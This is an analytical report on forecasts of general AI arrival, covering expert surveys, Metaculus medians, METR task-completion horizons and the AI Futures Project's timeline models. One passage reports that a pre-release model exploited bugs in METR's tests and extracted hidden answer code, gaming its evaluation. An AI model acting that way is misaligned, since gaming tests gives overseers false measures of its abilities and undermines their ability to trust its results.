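Todd had also made a forecast for a nearer date, giving a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which scores 0.86 on the Brier scale. He had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new mathematical ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who expected such progress. When he predicted it in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but there were so many public forecasts about AI that someone was likely to be right whatever happened.

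Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress by more than AI experts had across all the forecasts he scored. He suggests that when the leaders of AI companies said something would happen in six months, it was safer to expect it in six to eighteen months. Todd chose the forecasts himself and included his own, so his review is informed but not a controlled comparison. He also lists a cautious forecast that has been right so far, which is that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Most forecasters had made it.

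### From a missed benchmark to an AGI date

Correcting the HLMI timeline in proportion to the error on another forecast has already failed. In ESPAI's 2023 survey, the median date for solving a famous mathematics problem was 27 years away, and one was solved in about three. The same survey put HLMI 24 years away. Dividing that by the same factor of nine gives an arrival date in the middle of 2026, but HLMI didn't arrive then.

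Whether forecasters should change their predicted date for general AI depends on why they chose it. In April 2026, the best 80% task-completion horizon was 1.5 hours. Two forecasters at that time might both expect it to double every seven months, then learn that it is doubling every four.

The first forecaster thinks that AI will amount to AGI when the horizon reaches a working month, or about 167 hours. That is 6.8 doublings away, which would take four years at the old rate and about two years and three months at the new one, so the forecaster's timeline should shrink by more than 40%.

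The second forecaster agrees about the horizon but thinks AGI also needs a separate breakthrough, perhaps an ability to keep learning on the job as people do, which has a constant 3% chance of arriving each year. That gives a 26% chance of AGI within ten years and a median 23 years away. Both figures are the same at either doubling rate, because the horizon will be long enough well before then. This forecaster was just as wrong about the benchmark but has no reason to change the median.

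The exception is if faster progress makes the missing breakthrough more likely. AI that can settle old problems in mathematics may be able to help with AI research, and if it can, 3% a year is too low. Whether progress has this effect seems to me the most important question for anyone in the second forecaster's position, and a benchmark score alone isn't enough to answer it.

The mathematics results matter most to people who argued that AGI was far off because AI could only rework existing knowledge. They can no longer rely on that premise, and should move their dates earlier unless they have another reason for them. The results tell us much less about robots, or about long, messy projects that are hard to check. Mathematics is unusually suitable for AI because a computer can check a proof.

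A sceptic can dismiss a high benchmark score as success on an artificial test, but it is harder to dismiss revenue that grew nearly fivefold in a year, because customers are unlikely to spend that much more on something that isn't useful. Forecasters who underestimated both benchmarks and revenue have some reason to suspect that they underestimate AI in general, and to shorten their timelines a little even if they can't say exactly where they went wrong. They should not treat the two as fully independent evidence, though, since better models raised both.

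HLMI and LEAP's version of AGI also depend on the slowest tasks, and forecasters have been poor at identifying those. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander checked ESPAI's forecasts for 32 milestones. By his grading, the 2016 respondents had been too early on six and too late on six, which looks like good calibration. The 2022 respondents answered the same questions and were too late on all nine milestones that AI had reached, including some reached before the survey. ChatGPT achieved five milestones more or less immediately, three months after the survey had put them four to ten years away.

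The 2022 respondents also got the order of the milestones wrong. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order they expected and the order in which AI reached them. They expected AI to beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds before it reached any other milestone, and it still hadn't done so when he wrote. The 2016 respondents had expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best people by about 2021, and that hadn't happened either. A forecaster can therefore predict dates that are much too late for most tasks but too early for the last one, which sets the date for HLMI.

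The next XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligent AI, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If Bostrom affirms it, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one (99% to 91%), which is almost no evidence about which group is right about 2050.

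## How forecast dates move when the question is asked again

Forecasters sometimes move their date for general AI after finding that they misjudged a benchmark. A moved date doesn't prove that the first one was worthless, though critics often treat it as proof. Even someone who reasons perfectly will revise their date, and part of that revision is predictable.

### What coherent revision looks like

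Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2040 but expects to say 50% next year, after seeing the year's news. That forecaster already believes the news will be encouraging, so the right answer today is 50%. In general, for any event *A*,

P(A) today = the average of P(A) later

where the average covers everything the forecaster might learn, weighted by how likely each possibility is. This follows from the rules of probability, because the chance of *A* is the chance of each possible piece of news, multiplied by the chance of *A* given that news, all added together.

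The condition applies to probabilities but not to dates. At the start of 2027, the invented forecaster in this report's first table gave a 5% chance of arrival that year and a median at the end of 2034. If 2027 passes without the milestone and brings no other news, the remaining 95 percentage points have to cover every possibility, so the new median comes after half of them, 47.5. That is the 52.5% point on the old curve, which is early in 2036. The median has moved from 8 years away to 8¼, although the forecaster has made no mistake.

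The probabilities still satisfy the condition. The chance of AGI arriving by the end of 2034 has fallen from 50% to 45/95, or 47.4%. A year earlier, the forecaster saw a 95% chance that AGI wouldn't arrive within the year, which would lower the figure to 47.4%, and a 5% chance that it would, which would raise the figure to 100%. The average is 0.95 × 47.4% + 0.05 × 100% = 50%. But people still waiting for AGI see only the cases where it hasn't arrived, and in those cases the forecast date moves later unless encouraging news offsets the effect of the wait.

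Coherence also limits how much a probability should change over time. If it starts at *p*, the squares of all its changes until the question resolves should add up to p(1 − p) on average. For a question that starts at 50%, that is 0.25, equivalent to 25 changes of ten percentage points each. Forecasters who average much more movement than this over many questions are overreacting to news.

### Three patterns

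When a forecast is repeated, its date can stay the same, as Kurzweil's 2029 has, so the wait shrinks by a year each year. The date can also move a year later every year, so the wait stays the same, as in the joke that AI is always twenty years off. Or the date can move earlier, so the wait shrinks by more than a year each year.

Under a constant hazard rate, the forecast date recedes by a year for every year without AGI because the expected wait stays the same. A receding date can therefore be consistent, even though it looks the most suspicious. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the median moves two years later for every year without AGI. A fixed date requires either some encouraging news or an initial belief that AGI could not arrive in the years that have since passed. A date that moves earlier requires more encouraging news than a fixed date does.

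### Expert surveys since 2009

AI Impacts lists these results in *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), which it later extended to 2023. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed the four groups in the second row.

| Survey | Respondents | What AI must do | 50% date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 21 people at an AGI conference | Pass the Turing test | 2040 | 31 |
| 2012–2013 | 170 people in four groups | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 | 27–37 |
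| 2016 (ESPAI) | 352 machine learning authors | HLMI | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 (ESPAI) | 461 machine learning authors | HLMI | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 (ESPAI) | 1,714 AI authors | HLMI | 2047 | 24 |

Between 2013 and 2016 the date moved at least eleven years later, much more than three years without general AI would justify at a constant hazard. But the 2016 milestone, doing every task better and more cheaply than people, is much harder than the 2013 one, doing most professions as well as a typical person. The respondents also changed. The 2013 group included people at AGI conferences, who AI Impacts warns are probably biased towards early dates. ESPAI also gave half its respondents the fixed-years wording, which produces later dates. Given these changes, the comparison is no evidence that anyone became more pessimistic.

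The three ESPAI surveys used the same definition. The forecast date hardly moved from 2016 to 2022, which fits the first pattern. But when the team asked again fourteen months after the 2022 survey closed, the date was 13 years earlier.

The 13-year shift in the median, from 2060 to 2047, reflects a modest change in probability. The 2022 forecast reached 10% in 2029 and 50% in 2060, and a straight line between those points gives 33% by 2047. The 2023 respondents gave 50% by 2047, so the probability for that year rose by about 17 percentage points, or less if the 2022 curve rose fastest in its early years. When a cumulative curve is nearly flat, even a small change in probability moves the median by many years. This may also explain why the much more distant FAOL date moved from 2136 in 2016 to 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023.

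Grace and colleagues had also expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, but they found that authors from the new venues had similar opinions to the rest. Wording doesn't explain the change either. Even the fixed-years group in 2023 put the 50% date 34 years away, closer than the 37 years from both wordings combined in 2022. Among people given fixed probabilities, the change was very unlikely to be due to sampling chance (p = 0.0001).

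### The Metaculus AGI question

On the forecasting site Metaculus, people can change their forecasts whenever they like. Matthew Barnett opened the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* in August 2020, and about 1,900 people have now answered it. To count as general, the AI has to meet four conditions, one of which involves robotics.

| Date of forecast | Median arrival date | Years away |
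|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | About 50 |
| December 2024 | January 2032 | 7 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 5 |
| October 2025 | October 2033 | 8 |
| February 2026 | 2033 | 7 |
| Late 2026 | April 2030 | 3½ |

The 2020 and February 2026 figures come from *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. The review criticises the definition as too strict, because robotics could delay the date even if AI can already do most remote work, and as too loose, because a system could meet all four conditions without being able to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas.

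All three patterns appear in this series. The date moved about 40 years earlier by February 2025, then moved later by more than the time that passed, and then moved earlier again. The latest median, 15 April 2030, is only eleven days later than the one in February 2025. Someone who compared only those two medians would have concluded that the community hadn't changed its mind.

The probabilities again moved less than the dates. In December 2024, the community gave a 25% chance of AGI by July 2027 and 50% by January 2032, which implies about 40% by April 2030. Two months later, it gave 50% by April 2030. A change of about ten percentage points had made the median date 21 months earlier. A coherent forecaster could easily make a handful of changes that size, although these snapshots miss any movement between them.

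#### A receding date that hid good news

Metaculus also has a question with easier conditions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. In December 2024 its median was December 2026, two years away. By September 2025 the median was April 2027, and by October it was August 2027. Over those ten months the median moved eight months later, which is close to the second pattern.

The community's forecast became more optimistic even though its median date moved later. In December 2024 it gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI would arrive by 10 September 2025, a 50% chance by December 2026 and a 75% chance by October 2029. When the September date passed, a forecaster who had learned nothing else should have moved the median to the 62.5% point of the old curve, in early 2028 or later. The community moved it only to April 2027. Either other news must have made its members more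 optimistic, or new members must have been more optimistic than the old ones.

### Changes of mind and changes of sample

A different set of people answers each ESPAI survey, and anyone can join Metaculus, so either forecast could move without anyone changing their mind. Asking the same people again is the direct way to separate changes of opinion from changes in who answers.

For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues contacted all 352 respondents to the 2016 ESPAI again in late 2019 and early 2020. Of the 84 who replied, 49 gave usable answers that the team could match with their 2016 answers. The combined 50% date for HLMI among these 49 moved from 2062 to 2076.

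The team also surveyed a new group of 289 authors, who gave 2060. When the team reanalysed the full 2016 survey by the same method, it got 2058, so opinion looked stable among new respondents, even though it looked more pessimistic when the same people were asked again. However, the recontacted group answered the original HLMI question, while the new group was asked about an easier milestone, machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. If the new respondents paid attention to the definition, they would have given a later date for HLMI, so the apparent stability may hide some pessimism. But the inconsistent survey answers about tasks and occupations suggest that they may not have paid much attention.

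The 14-year shift in the recontacted group was not statistically significant. Asking the same people again avoids the noise from comparing optimists with pessimists, but the amount by which each person's answer changes still varies. Suppose the individual changes have a standard deviation of 50 years, which is plausible when many people give dates a century away. The average change among 49 people then has a standard error of 50/√49, or about 7 years, so an average shift smaller than about 14 years could easily be chance. Detecting a shift of 7 years would require about 200 people. Asking the same people twice within a month would show how much of the variation comes from people failing to reproduce a guess.

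People who reply a second time may also differ from those who don't. Among the 2016 respondents, 29% of those who didn't reply again had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 14% of those who did, and researchers educated in Asia tend to expect HLMI much sooner. This would bias the measured *change* only if the two groups revised their forecasts differently, which nobody can check. A matched panel of this size can rule out a huge change of mind among the people who stayed in it, but not establish a moderate one. The 2062 and 2076 dates are best read as showing that these researchers had probably not become much more optimistic by early 2020.

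No similar study asked the same people again over the more important period from 2022 to 2023. Some evidence suggests that individuals changed their minds then. 80,000 Hours reports that Samotsvety, a small team of very successful forecasters, gave considerably earlier AGI dates in 2023 than in 2022. LEAP surveys the same panellists repeatedly, so it should eventually provide better evidence.

### Why the big revisions happened

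The obvious explanation for the 2023 shift is that OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two surveys. 80,000 Hours concludes that AI researchers were "just as surprised as everyone else". In 2022 they had expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027, but it could arguably do so by 2023.

Grace and colleagues repeated 32 questions from 2022 about when AI would be able to do particular tasks. The expected dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, with an average change of only one year. If news about particular abilities had caused the whole shift in the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), these dates should have moved a lot too. Most of the tasks were expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move, but the expected wait for HLMI shrank by more than a third.

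The opposite happened in 2019. Zhang and colleagues found that 13 of 18 milestones had moved earlier since 2016, some by decades. The date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller went from 2059 to 2034, yet the HLMI date barely moved. They also found no significant correlation between the dates people gave for milestones and for HLMI. Researchers don't seem to work out their HLMI date from a list of remaining tasks. I suspect ChatGPT changed their general impression of how far AI had come, and that this impression affects their HLMI answer more than any list does.

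Herding, in which forecasters copy one another instead of weighing the evidence, could also produce large revisions. It should make individual forecasts bunch together, but answers in ESPAI remained widely spread in 2023. Copying is easier on Metaculus, which shows the community's forecast next to each person's own. In November 2026, the AGI question's list of key factors included a timelines update from the AI Futures Project, whose dates had moved earlier that year. Agreement between two forecasts is weaker evidence when one has influenced the other.

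Some forecasters also neglected trends. Todd recalls that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or revert to the older trend, so he set many of his forecasts about halfway between the two. That is reasonable for someone who thinks both equally likely, and they should expect to revise substantially in one direction or the other. But Todd also thinks he gave too little weight to further acceleration, which was an avoidable mistake. His forecasts became more accurate after he corrected it.

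### Whether to expect more of the same

If forecasters expect their own probabilities to keep rising, they should raise them now. But someone who finds that another group reacts too slowly to progress can predict where that group's forecast date will move, and should use the predicted date now.

The evidence that forecasters react slowly is strongest for recent years, when most groups underestimated AI on the questions that have resolved. It is weaker over longer periods. Zhang and colleagues report that the 2016 respondents' forecasts implied about four milestones would be reached by January 2022, but two were. The difference was not significant, though it was in the direction of overoptimism. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts of AI research benchmarks were mostly accurate, so some forecasters may already have caught up.

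Extending the past drift in forecast dates predicts later forecasts poorly. The 50% date was 2040 in the 2009 survey and 2074 in a 2018 survey of conference participants. Continuing that trend would have put the date in the 2090s by 2023, but ESPAI's respondents that year gave 2047. The Metaculus date moved earlier by about nine years per year between 2020 and February 2025. At that rate, the forecast would have implied that AGI would arrive in August 2025, but by October the community's median was 2033.

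The most recent revision can also move a forecast away from the correct date. ESPAI's 50% date for AI solving a famous mathematics problem went from about 2050 in the 2023 survey to 2054 in the 2024 survey, according to Todd. The two figures may have been calculated differently, but the date had not moved much earlier, even though AI would solve such a problem within two years.

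## Forecasts built from trends and models

Instead of asking people when general AI will arrive, a forecaster can try to calculate the date from things that researchers measure. The forecaster picks a quantity with a record, fits a curve to its growth, decides what level would amount to the milestone, and reads off when the curve gets there. If the quantity stands at *x*, doubles every *d* months and has to reach *X*, the wait is

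d × log₂(X/x)

A quantity that starts at 10 and doubles every six months reaches 1,000 after 6.6 doublings, or about 40 months. Forecasters can measure the current level and the doubling time, but they have to guess the level required for the milestone, because nobody can measure it until the milestone has arrived.

### Biological anchors

In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She based her estimates on biology. They ranged from the computation a human brain does while growing up, roughly 10^24 operations, to the computation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, roughly 10^41. Cotra weighted the estimates, allowed for cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets, and got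 a median arrival date of about 2050 for transformative AI.

Cotra's lowest and highest anchors are 56 doublings of compute apart, so the date she forecast depended heavily on how much weight she gave each anchor. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, partly because she was now picturing AI that automates research, which is easier to achieve than what she had pictured before. She has since joined METR, and her 2026 forecasts start from what AI systems can do.

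### How METR fits its curve

METR's task-completion horizon is now the most widely used measure for this kind of forecast. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project called it, despite its flaws, the "best individual piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation".

For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of people's successful times as the length of the task. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. These people start out unfamiliar with the project, as a new employee would, so someone who did such work every day would probably be faster. The AI agent tries each task six times.

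Setting the chance of success to 0.8 in METR's formula gives the 80% horizon:

h₈₀ = h × 0.25^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon when the slope β is 1, and about a tenth when β is 0.6. Any error in the slope therefore causes an error in the 80% figure.

An agent's success rate can vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't imply a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

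METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates. The estimate depends on which years and tasks the fit includes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and compared the results.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
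| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new figure for the period since 2019 still uses old estimates for the earliest models. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. This made the trend steeper even though the models themselves had not changed. Ten more doublings would take 5.4 years at the slowest of these rates and 2.4 years at the fastest.

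### Why the estimates grew noisy

Estimating a model's 50% horizon from a fitted curve requires failures as well as successes, and by early 2026 the best models were failing few of the available tasks. Cotra reports that the set had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR put the model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or more than a year of progress at four months per doubling, so the measurement could hardly show whether the model was ahead of the trend.

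METR's figures for how long tasks take people are also least reliable for the longest tasks. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest.

Cheating has also made time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model exploited bugs in the tests and in one case extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those runs.

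The doubling time is more robust than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in how long the tasks take people through the whole calculation. A systematic error moved the horizons by a factor of up to 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the slope of the trend. At four months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 moves the forecast date by only about five months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

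Increasing an AI's time horizon by the same factor may not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with task length outside that range. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

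The recent acceleration looks larger when difficulty is taken into account. In Understanding AI's figures, the longest time horizon rose from 4 minutes in March 2023 to 40 minutes in December 2024, doubling about every six months over a mostly easy range. It then rose to 12 hours by February 2026, doubling every three and a half months over a harder range.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest measurements, which use a new set of much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. A 40-hour week matches the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast and is well short of the 100 hours she guessed in March.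 The comparison is loose because the tasks have changed.

### Clean tasks and messy work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large fraction of knowledge workers. METR warns against that reading. Its tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that are hard to grade. When METR judged agents' work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring, their performance dropped substantially.

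The November update also included tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A defender of the extrapolation can reply that time horizons may differ in length between kinds of work but grow at similar rates. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tested this in areas such as self-driving and computer use, and METR says it found similar exponential trends. If that holds for real work, the messiness of such work only delays the forecast date.

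The length of the delay would depend on the size of the gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. A constant factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would be a delay of 18 months at the latest rate, too short to support a forecast of general AI in 2060.

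But Naam also found that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October, because the internal horizon grew more slowly. Suppose the benchmark horizon doubles every four months and needs ten more doublings, which takes 40 months. If the horizon for real work starts five doublings behind and doubles every eight months, it needs 15 doublings and takes ten years. Whether the two horizons grow at the same rate therefore matters far more than the size of the gap today, and four months of data from one company is not enough to tell.

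### Where the curve goes and where to stop it

Nobody knows what task-completion horizon an AI would need to qualify as an Automated Coder. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo had cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years of human work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removed 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his four-month doubling time. The change may well have been right, but an extrapolation still depends on the forecaster's impressions if he changes the target when a new model impresses him.

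The shape of the curve can matter more than the target. Suppose two forecasters agree that the horizon's next doubling will take four months. One expects every later doubling to take four months too. The other expects each doubling to take 10% less time than the one before, so that *n* doublings take 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. The table shows the horizon each expects, as a multiple of today's.

| Months from now | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
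|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 4.3 |
| 12 | 8 | 10 |
| 24 | 64 | 415 |
| 36 | 512 | 3.8 million |
| 40 | 1,024 | No limit |

For most of the first year, the difference between the curves is much smaller than the error in any one measurement. By the third year they give very different forecasts, and the faster one reaches every finite target by 40 months. As with Farmer and Lafond's technology costs, a small uncertainty about the trend becomes a large uncertainty in the long-range forecast.

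The choice of curve also changes how much the target matters. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours in April 2026. On the slower curve, it takes 41 months to reach a working year of 2,000 hours and 47 months to reach three working years. On the faster curve, it takes 27 and 29 months. The exact threshold therefore matters little to people who expect accelerating growth, but their critics have good reason to argue about it.

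Cotra's argument for eventual acceleration is that long projects can be divided into shorter ones. Few jobs inherently take a year in the way that fixing one bug inherently takes an hour. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might plan a large project while others did the pieces, and the time horizon would no longer be a useful measure for such projects. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding all of it, and dividing six months of work cleanly might itself take two months.

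Past data are of limited use in choosing a curve. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data on models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and tested them on data held back from the fitting. Three of the measures had clearly accelerated, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

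A one-time speed-up from a new method and growth that keeps accelerating both make the recent trend steeper than the old one, so a steeper trend could reflect either. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd raised the same doubt about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was above the earlier trend. An unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic might not be able to repeat, could explain the jump.

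### A model with three parameters

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project looked for a quantity with a less arbitrary target and settled on coding speed-up, or how many times faster AI makes the software engineers at a leading AI company. With no help from AI the speed-up is 1, so the project extrapolates the excess over 1. If the speed-up is *u* now and has to reach *U*, and the excess doubles every *d* months, the wait is

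d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20x for the Automated Coder. The excess over 1x has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, these take about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. The next table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

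| Change | Doublings needed | Wait | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 10 months | 4.2 | 42 months | March 2030 |
| Target of 10x | 3.2 | 16 months | December 2027 |
| Target of 40x | 5.3 | 26 months | October 2028 |
| Speed-up now 4x | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Speed-up now 1.5x | 5.2 | 26 months | October 2028 |
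| Speed-up now 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 months | April 2030 |

The forecast date depends least on the target, which is the method's main attraction. Doubling the target adds about five months, while doubling the doubling time adds 21. The present speed-up would matter as little as the target if people roughly agreed on it, but Kokotajlo considered estimates from 1.04x to 4x. The gain over 1x is 75 times as large at the top of that range as at the bottom, and going from one end to the other moves the date by 31 months.

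The simple model uses a constant doubling time, though the project expects the doublings to get somewhat shorter. Kokotajlo's overall median for the Automated Coder was therefore November 2027, earlier than the model's.

#### What the speed-up estimates are worth

The 4x figure comes from Anthropic's staff. The speed-up they reported rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain over normal speed grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. The project lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo used five months out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

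People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR (2026) also reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions.

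The AI Futures Project replies that a constant bias would not distort the estimated growth rate. If staff always report three times the true excess, their reports still give the correct doubling time. The estimate would be too short only if the bias had grown over those seven months. This is correct, but enthusiasm about a striking new model could have increased the bias.

Other respondents give much slower growth. In a survey by METR (2026), participants estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and they expected 2.5x in March 2027. The gain above 1x doubled about every seven months over the first year, but their forecast for the second year implies a doubling time of more than 20 months. Growth from 2x in March 2026 would reach a 20x target in August 2028 at the first rate and in 2033 at the second. The value of someone's work is not the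 same as coding speed, and METR expects it to rise less. Still, a forecast date can move by years when it depends on the difference between two guesses.

A randomised trial avoids self-reports but has become harder to run. When METR (2026) tried to repeat its trial with newer models, some developers refused to take part or withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work. The measured speed-up of 1.04x to 1.2x was therefore probably too low. Many developers also ran several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to define.

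METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested a way around these problems in a pilot that so far covers a single task, making a training script run faster. METR randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Because this measures the gain over an earlier model rather than over working without AI, it is more useful for estimating how fast the speed-up is growing than how large it is. If Opus 4.6 gave a speed-up of 2x on this task, Fable 5 would give 3.6x, and the excess over 1x would have doubled 1.4 times between the two models.

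### The AI Futures Project's revisions

*AI 2027* put full automation of coding in early 2027 and superintelligence around the end of that year. The project's December 2025 model gave later dates, mainly because its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated was lower. The project's median dates for the Automated Coder milestone have since moved earlier.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
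|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April revision had several causes besides Kokotajlo's lower target. METR's new task set had produced a faster trend, and new models had stayed on that trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo and colleagues also gave some weight to AI company researchers' continued predictions of early automation, while noting that many other researchers disagreed.

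In August the project added coding speed-up and AI companies' revenue as alternatives to the task-completion horizon. All three gave similar dates, which the project found somewhat encouraging. But the same few people chose the inputs to all three, which makes the agreement weaker evidence.

#### Grading the scenario's pace

The project has also compared events with *AI 2027* itself. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) puts the overall pace for 2025 at roughly 65%, where 100% means as fast as the scenario predicted.

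Results varied widely by measure. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The 80% task-completion horizon grew at 104% of the pace the project intended to predict, but at 66% of the pace on its published chart, which contained an error. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories raises the overall grade to 75%.

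At 65% of the scenario's pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The project estimated the pace at about 75% by July and 70–90% in August. At 80%, without allowing for slower growth, the rise would start in mid-2027.

For the average to rise from 65% at the end of 2025 to 80% by mid-August, progress between those dates would have had to run at nearly the scenario's full pace. Some of the increase may instead come from better data about 2025.

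### The November estimate

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how a METR team worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The team interviewed about fifteen staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

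Different ways of analysing the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Applying that share to the excess of 0.9 gives a speed-up due to AI of about 1.7x.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that the evidence often had several plausible interpretations. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration as low as 1.3x or as high as 3x.

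Lifland and colleagues report that even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's August models gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November. They estimate that the actual acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although most other measures were behind it.

A forecaster who trusted that model completely should have doubted the estimate. At a starting probability of 4%, the odds against that much acceleration are 24 to 1. For it to become more likely than not, METR's report would have to be more than 24 times as likely in a world with that much acceleration as in a world with less. An estimate with such a wide range probably does not provide such strong evidence. The project instead concluded that its model was wrong, but could not establish why.

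The project's forecasters used several extrapolations, and all of them now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. METR's report was the biggest reason. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the Superhuman AI Researcher sooner than the other forecasters did, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

| Quantity or model | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste, extended at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
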